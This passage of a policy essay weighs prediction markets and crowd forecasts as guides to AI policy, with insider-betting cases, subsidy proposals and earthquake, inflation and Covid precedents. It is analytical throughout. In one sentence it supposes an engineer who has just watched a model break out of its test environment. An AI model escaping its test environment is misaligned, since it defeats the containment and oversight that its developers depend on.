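In 2003 the senators feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks, but the best-documented military case so far involves an American soldier. US prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces master sergeant, of betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan the secret operation to capture him. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that Van Dyke staked $34,000 on the commercial platform Polymarket and allegedly won more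 than $400,000. The contracts were on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by 31 January and whether Maduro would be out by then.

So he paid about 8 cents for every dollar he collected. An official reading the price would have seen a small risk, at a time when the soldier knew that planning was under way. His purchases presumably pushed the price towards the truth, as insider trades should in the theory of prediction markets. But the Pentagon already knew about the operation, so it was people in Caracas who could have learned something from the price.

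A grand jury indicted Van Dyke in April 2026 over his bets on Maduro's capture, on charges that included insider trading, wire fraud and theft of classified information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, also brought a civil case. His lawyers argue that he was gambling, and that commodities trading law covers contracts of this kind, known as swaps, only if they are directly connected to an economic outcome. The judge asked the lawyers to consider Venezuela's oil, and prosecutors replied that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The trial was due to open on 7 December 2026, with the court yet to decide whether the contracts count as swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

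If such contracts are only gambling, the rules against insider trading in commodities may not cover most bets on what governments do. The judge seemed less concerned with how the contracts are defined. She told the lawyers that the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of classified information and that the swap was "just part of it".

Insider betting has also been alleged at Google, which develops AI, although the bets were not about AI. Prosecutors say a Google security engineer made more than $1 million by using inside information to bet on what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that he was gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026,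 quoting Wired). That same month, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on companies the firm audited. By then, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

An engineer who has just watched a model break out of its test environment could correct a market price that is too low. Barring her from trading would deprive the market of the most useful information it could get, but letting her trade would allow her to profit from her employer's secrets, and she might even gain from keeping quiet about the danger until she has finished buying. Abaluck suggests that companies give employees money to trade on internal markets. This would avoid the theft of secrets because the company agrees to it, but employees might hesitate to bet openly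 that their own product is dangerous.

### Should AI companies pay for the markets?

Existing prediction markets on AI are small. Asterisk's review of the two largest commercial platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, found dozens of markets, mostly about which company would have the top model on a given date, with $25 million of trading in total. It judged them too poor to help anyone make a decision.

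The economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and charitable donors pay to improve these markets. A sponsor would deposit money in a contract, and the platform would use it to reward people who post offers to buy and sell. This would make trading cheaper for everyone else and might attract enough people to sustain the market without the subsidy. The traders who set the price would still risk their own money.

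The proposed contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and some would cover what AI systems will be able to do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for about 830 occupations, so there would be little argument about who had won. A government planning to retrain bookkeepers needs to know which other jobs will still exist when the retraining ends.

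Traders would find it hard to manipulate these contracts by changing the outcome itself. A trader with a few million dollars might distort the sales of a single product, but couldn't noticeably change the number of bookkeepers in the United States. Fradkin and colleagues therefore reject questions about small quantities. They also reject questions that nobody can check, such as whether AI *caused* a change in sales. The price of a bookkeeping contract would therefore reflect every influence on bookkeepers' jobs, and an official would still have to work out how much was due to AI.

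More liquidity would also make prices harder to push. If b in the earlier example were $1 million instead of $10,000, moving the price from 2 to 12 per cent would cost about $70,000 in expectation instead of $700. A trader who corrected the price could expect to earn the same $70,000, enough to pay for serious research. But she would have to put up $1.8 million, and her return would still be 3.9 per cent. More liquidity increases the reward for research but doesn't compensate traders for waiting, so five-year contracts would also need to pay interest. Fradkin and colleagues recognise that long contracts must make up for the interest traders lose, but say they don't know how much sponsorship would be enough.

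Evidence is mixed on whether more money makes prediction markets more accurate. Asterisk's review found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but it found no significant relationship among shorter markets. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, whose contracts would last years. But heavily traded markets may also differ from lightly traded ones in other ways, so the comparison can't show how a subsidy would affect accuracy.

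A bigger worry is who the sponsors would be. AI companies have the money and know more than anyone about their unreleased models, but they also have a strong interest in how worried governments are. A sponsor could benefit without manipulating the price, by paying for contracts on productivity but not on job losses or accidents. Officials would then have good forecasts of the welcome effects and none of the unwelcome ones. One reader of the proposal adds that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that suggests confidence but reflects no new information.

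Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body choose the questions. Sponsors would have to publish any trades they make in the markets they support. Markets run this way would be worth trying for jobs and wages, where official statistics settle every question within a few years. They would be much less useful for forecasting catastrophe. The Sentinel post describes a hypothetical $1 million of liquidity on each of 100 AI questions, but even its author doubts that this is the most efficient way to spend $100 million.

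## Whether governments can justify relying on crowd forecasts

A government that shuts down a business because of a forecast can find the forecast hard to defend to the owner, even if it was honest and well run. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want governments to ignore estimates of extinction risk, think such a number can't justify burdensome limits on freedom. Yet nuclear regulators, central banks and health agencies routinely use combined expert judgements, and they can usually explain why. Their methods would work well for forecasts of AI incidents but would help much less with extinction, because experts have no agreed model of how AI would cause it and no outcomes to learn from.

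### Reasons that citizens can examine

People can't opt out of a government's policy the way they can ignore published odds on a horse race. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. They say the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

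They think explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which might force a small company that builds its products on open models to close. The company could fairly ask why the government puts the risk at 3 per cent rather than 0.03 per cent. If the government could cite only the median expert's estimate, the company would have no reasoning to check or dispute.

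They set a lower standard for cheaper measures. They think a government preparing for job losses has less need to convince every reasonable person that its forecast is sound. They also don't object to companies using extinction forecasts in their own decisions.

Officials who quote a probability may not agree on how worrying it is, so a voter who hears "15 per cent" from a minister can't tell whether the minister is worried. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times smaller.

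### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that doing nothing also relies on a probability. In the earlier hypothetical example, compulsory security and testing broke even at a 2 per cent chance of disaster. A government that accepts those costs and benefits but doesn't require these measures is acting as if the risk were below 2 per cent. People who might die in the disaster could reasonably reject that assumption.

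Ignoring forecasts is therefore not neutral, though a state may still need stronger reasons to forbid something than to permit it. That view is most convincing when people endanger only themselves, but an AI company whose model might help to start an epidemic endangers strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, so they leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. A government responsible for protecting those strangers must consider those reasons too.

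Another reply is that forecasters can publish their reasons. According to the Lowy Institute critic, some intelligence analysts use the word "forecasting" only for judgements that explain how an event could come about, and call the rest "fortune-telling". Narayanan and Kapoor also want explanations, and they praise the 2022 existential risk tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning. Publication let them examine that reasoning, which they found to be mostly speculation, such as an AI system cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

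Reasons are harder to attach to a crowd's number than to one person's. Suppose three forecasters each break the risk into two steps.

| Forecaster | Chance that very powerful AI arrives | Chance of disaster if it does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 90% | 10% | 1% |

The median forecast of disaster is 1 per cent. But a minister who explained it by quoting the median answer for each step would be defending a forecast of 9 per cent, because 90 per cent of 10 per cent is 9 per cent. Only B believes the 1 per cent figure, and does so because B doubts that powerful AI will arrive, which A and C think very likely. Published reasons therefore justify a decision only if the minister adopts one of the arguments as her own.

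A third reply is that officials already restrict people on expert advice. Lavazza and Farina (2020), in *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic*, describe how governments justified limits on movement by citing the authority of medical experts, which almost nobody questioned. This justification worked less well once experts disagreed. According to *Lessons From Italy's and Sweden's Policies in Fighting COVID-19*, both countries' approaches had scientific support, so the authority of experts could not settle which was right. The tournament showed that experts on AI disagree enough to cause the same problem. A government needs some further reason to trust a group of experts, and several official bodies have found one.

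### Earthquakes, inflation and epidemics

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a procedure for combining expert judgements about how hard the ground might shake at a nuclear plant. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) designed the procedure in the 1990s, and the commission updated its guidance on it in 2018. The European Central Bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* has asked economists for forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area since 1999. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States and Australia both combined forecasts from several research teams.

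| Forecast | Who chooses the experts | Published material | Who decides | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants | A project manager appointed by the plant's owner, with outside reviewers checking the choice | A report with reasons for each model and its weight | The regulator, which can reject the study | New earthquakes, faults and measurements |
| Euro-area inflation | The European Central Bank | Combined and individual answers, four times a year | The bank's Governing Council | Official figures within a year or two |
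| US Covid-19 cases | Nobody, since any team could submit | The forecasts and their scores | Health officials | Case counts within four weeks |
| Australian Covid-19 cases | The government, which hired a consortium | Weekly situation reports | Governments, advised by committees | Case counts within four weeks |
| Extinction from AI | Whoever runs the survey or tournament | Combined figures, sometimes with reasons | No settled arrangement | None |

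The earthquake studies are the closest precedent for forecasting AI catastrophe because they estimate rare events, such as the level of shaking that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening at a site in any year. Nobody can wait long enough to check these estimates against what happens, so the NRC relies on how the experts reach them. A team collects the data, hears researchers argue for competing models, and then weights the models. It must justify each weight in writing, along with any decision to leave a model out.

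A separate panel reviews the work from the start. Its members must confirm that the team has considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices, but they don't have to agree with the result. The NRC also warns that experts may anchor on familiar numbers, and suggests showing them early results only as ratios to a base case. NRC staff can watch the workshops, but they don't have to accept a study just because it followed the procedure. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC told the owners of all operating US nuclear plants to reassess their plants' earthquake hazards, and the owners used this procedure.

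As earthquake hazard studies illustrate, a government can justify acting on a forecast that nobody will ever score. But the experts in these studies agree on the outline of the problem. An earthquake starts at a source, the shaking travels along a path, and the ground at the site changes the shaking. Thousands of smaller earthquakes provide data on each part.

An AI panel could copy the written weights and the outside reviewers, but its members would disagree about what belongs in the model. A SSHAC study is meant to represent the whole range of defensible views. An AI study that did this might report a range as wide as the gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, and the government would still have to decide what to do.

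Inflation forecasts have the feedback that earthquake studies lack. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* that an average of 58 forecasters answer each round of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The bank looks for economists who have experience of the euro area and make their own forecasts. Its Governing Council considers the results at a meeting, and the bank publishes them on the next working day.

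The Council also kept the survey after its forecasts were very wrong. Two-year inflation forecasts made from 2020 onwards averaged 1.45 per cent, while inflation averaged 6.65 per cent. The Council could defend keeping the survey because it was only one input and everyone could see the mistake within two years. Most forecasters also changed their models or long-term forecasts in response to the pandemic and the surge in inflation. But the central banks' own staff have had a similar record over the years and also failed to foresee the surge. Consulting a second group of forecasters gives little protection against a shock that neither group expects.

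The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases, and its director occasionally used the forecasting project's work in public briefings. In December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that combined forecasts did better than other approaches, but that most forecasts failed when cases were rising fast. As three of the waves grew, ranges that should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time contained it less than half the time. The CDC still runs forecasting challenges for influenza and publishes the results, as in its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

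Australia used a smaller group that could explain its models to officials. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to four teams reviewed one another's forecasts every week. They left out a model if they found a technical fault or if its results differed greatly from what the group expected. This helped officials interpret the forecasts, but leaving out models with unexpected results could also remove the only one that detects something new. The combined forecast performed better than each team's own, but it too did worst around the peaks of the epidemic.

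A separate American project was closer to what AI officials need, because it made nearly two million projections of what would happen under particular policies. According to Penn State's *Many models are better than one for COVID-19 scenario projections, study finds* (2023), federal agencies received these projections to help with decisions on booster shots and vaccines for children.

A government could run a similar programme for AI incidents, publishing every forecast, scoring them each quarter and dropping any kind of forecast that failed. But no result would give it grounds to stop using forecasts of extinction. Experts also have a poor record on the related question of when AI will reach particular milestones. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 such predictions, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

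### Who controls the crowd

A crowd can forecast well without resembling the public, just as weather forecasters can. But whoever runs the forecast also chooses the questions, and that choice is partly political. The CDC runs its influenza challenges with public health officials and outside researchers, and *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* credits this process with keeping the questions relevant to public health. Research groups and their funders choose most of the questions about AI. A parliament that received a forecast of extinction every year, but none of wrongful arrests caused by AI, would probably neglect the arrests even if every forecast it received were accurate. An elected committee could reasonably choose some of the questions.

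The choice of forecasters matters more when nobody can check their forecasts. Between 60 and 65 per cent of the European Central Bank's forecasters work for financial institutions. If that biased their inflation forecasts, comparison with actual inflation would eventually reveal it. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetups, but no outcome will show whether that raised their estimates of extinction risk. Organisers can recruit more widely and publish each group's results separately, so that readers can at least see how much the choice of forecasters affects the results.

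Whoever funds a forecast can influence it without changing the forecasters' answers. The owner of a nuclear plant pays for the earthquake study and appoints the project manager, but is not supposed to intervene once work has begun. The rules for AI are weaker. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Many AI forecasts depend on test scores like that one, so a company could influence the outcome as well as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

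It is also unclear who answers for a mistake. The NRC expects the members of a SSHAC team to take "full intellectual ownership" of their final model. No one in a large crowd has to take ownership of its median forecast, because almost every member can truthfully say that she gave a different answer. An official who relies on a crowd should therefore sign a statement of which forecast she used, why she trusted it and what would change her mind. Under a tripwire, she could say that the rule gave her no choice, and voters would have to blame the legislators who set the threshold, some of whom might have left office years before.

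Prediction markets have the further problem that richer people can have more influence on the price. Suppose 100 traders with $100 each think a disaster has a 2 per cent chance, and one trader with $10,000 thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. If they all spend their whole budgets, as in Manski's model, half the money goes on each side and the price is 50 cents. If the rich trader also had only $100, the price would be 2 cents.

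Defenders of markets can argue that wealth plausibly comes to reflect skill in election betting, because elections settle every few years and good traders get richer while bad ones run out of money. But traders betting on AI catastrophe would have made almost all their money in other ways, so their wealth wouldn't reflect skill at forecasting it.

Yoon (2026), in *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*, objects that markets exclude people without spare money or knowledge of trading, while news organisations present the odds as a kind of poll. She also points out that foreigners can take part. One Frenchman made more than $80 million betting on Donald Trump's victory in 2024. She cites research finding that a $3,500 bet could move 97 per cent of markets on the 2026 midterm elections by five cents or more. A five-cent move would raise a forecast of AI disaster from 3 per cent to 8. If a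 forecast of 5 per cent triggered a pause in American AI development, a foreign AI company might be willing to pay for the bet that caused it.

Her other evidence is that a few skilled traders account for most of the markets' accuracy. This is a good reason not to treat a price as public opinion, but not a reason to doubt the forecast. The danger is that people confuse the price with public opinion. In another study she cites, the odds affected voters' views of which candidates could win, even though the voters distrusted prediction markets. A price for AI disaster shown on television every night could similarly affect how worried the public was, and politicians might then cite that worry as a reason to act.

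Trading with points instead of money would give everyone the same stake. The Lowy Institute critic says that markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate with real money, so using points might reduce accuracy. A prediction poll avoids the choice between points and money, and in the Good Judgment Project's experiment the best polls were more accurate than a market.

### Policies that don't depend on one number

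Governments could avoid much of this argument by choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say such policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend investments that are useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. For dangerous capabilities, they would plan for the earlier plausible dates, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building test facilities too soon. They also warn that people can use this argument to defend almost any safety spending. Rules that come too early can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and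 no one can measure how much innovation is lost as a result.

A government laboratory that tests AI systems could satisfy both pairs of authors if it also found ordinary security flaws. They disagree about more expensive measures. Suppose compulsory security and testing costs $20 billion, prevents $5 billion of fraud and cuts the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If that risk is zero, the measure loses $15 billion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's rule excludes it. The measure has an expected net gain of $35 billion if the risk is 5 per cent.

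A common way to choose without settling on a probability is to pick the option whose worst mistake would cost less. Requiring the tests could waste $15 billion, and not requiring them could forgo $35 billion, so under this rule the government should require them. But if the highest risk worth considering were 2 per cent, not requiring them would forgo at most $5 billion, and the government should not require them. The answer changes when that highest risk passes 3 per cent. Somebody still has to decide how high a risk is worth considering, which means judging the same disputed forecasts.

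Cheap measures also cannot always replace expensive ones. If the true risk were 30 per cent, the reporting and inspections in the earlier example would reduce it only to 29.7 per cent. A long halt to development would reduce it to 18 per cent and be worth its trillion-dollar cost. If the risk were negligible, however, the halt would waste nearly all of that money. No policy is right in both cases, so a government considering a halt has to decide which forecasts to believe and defend that choice to the people it affects.
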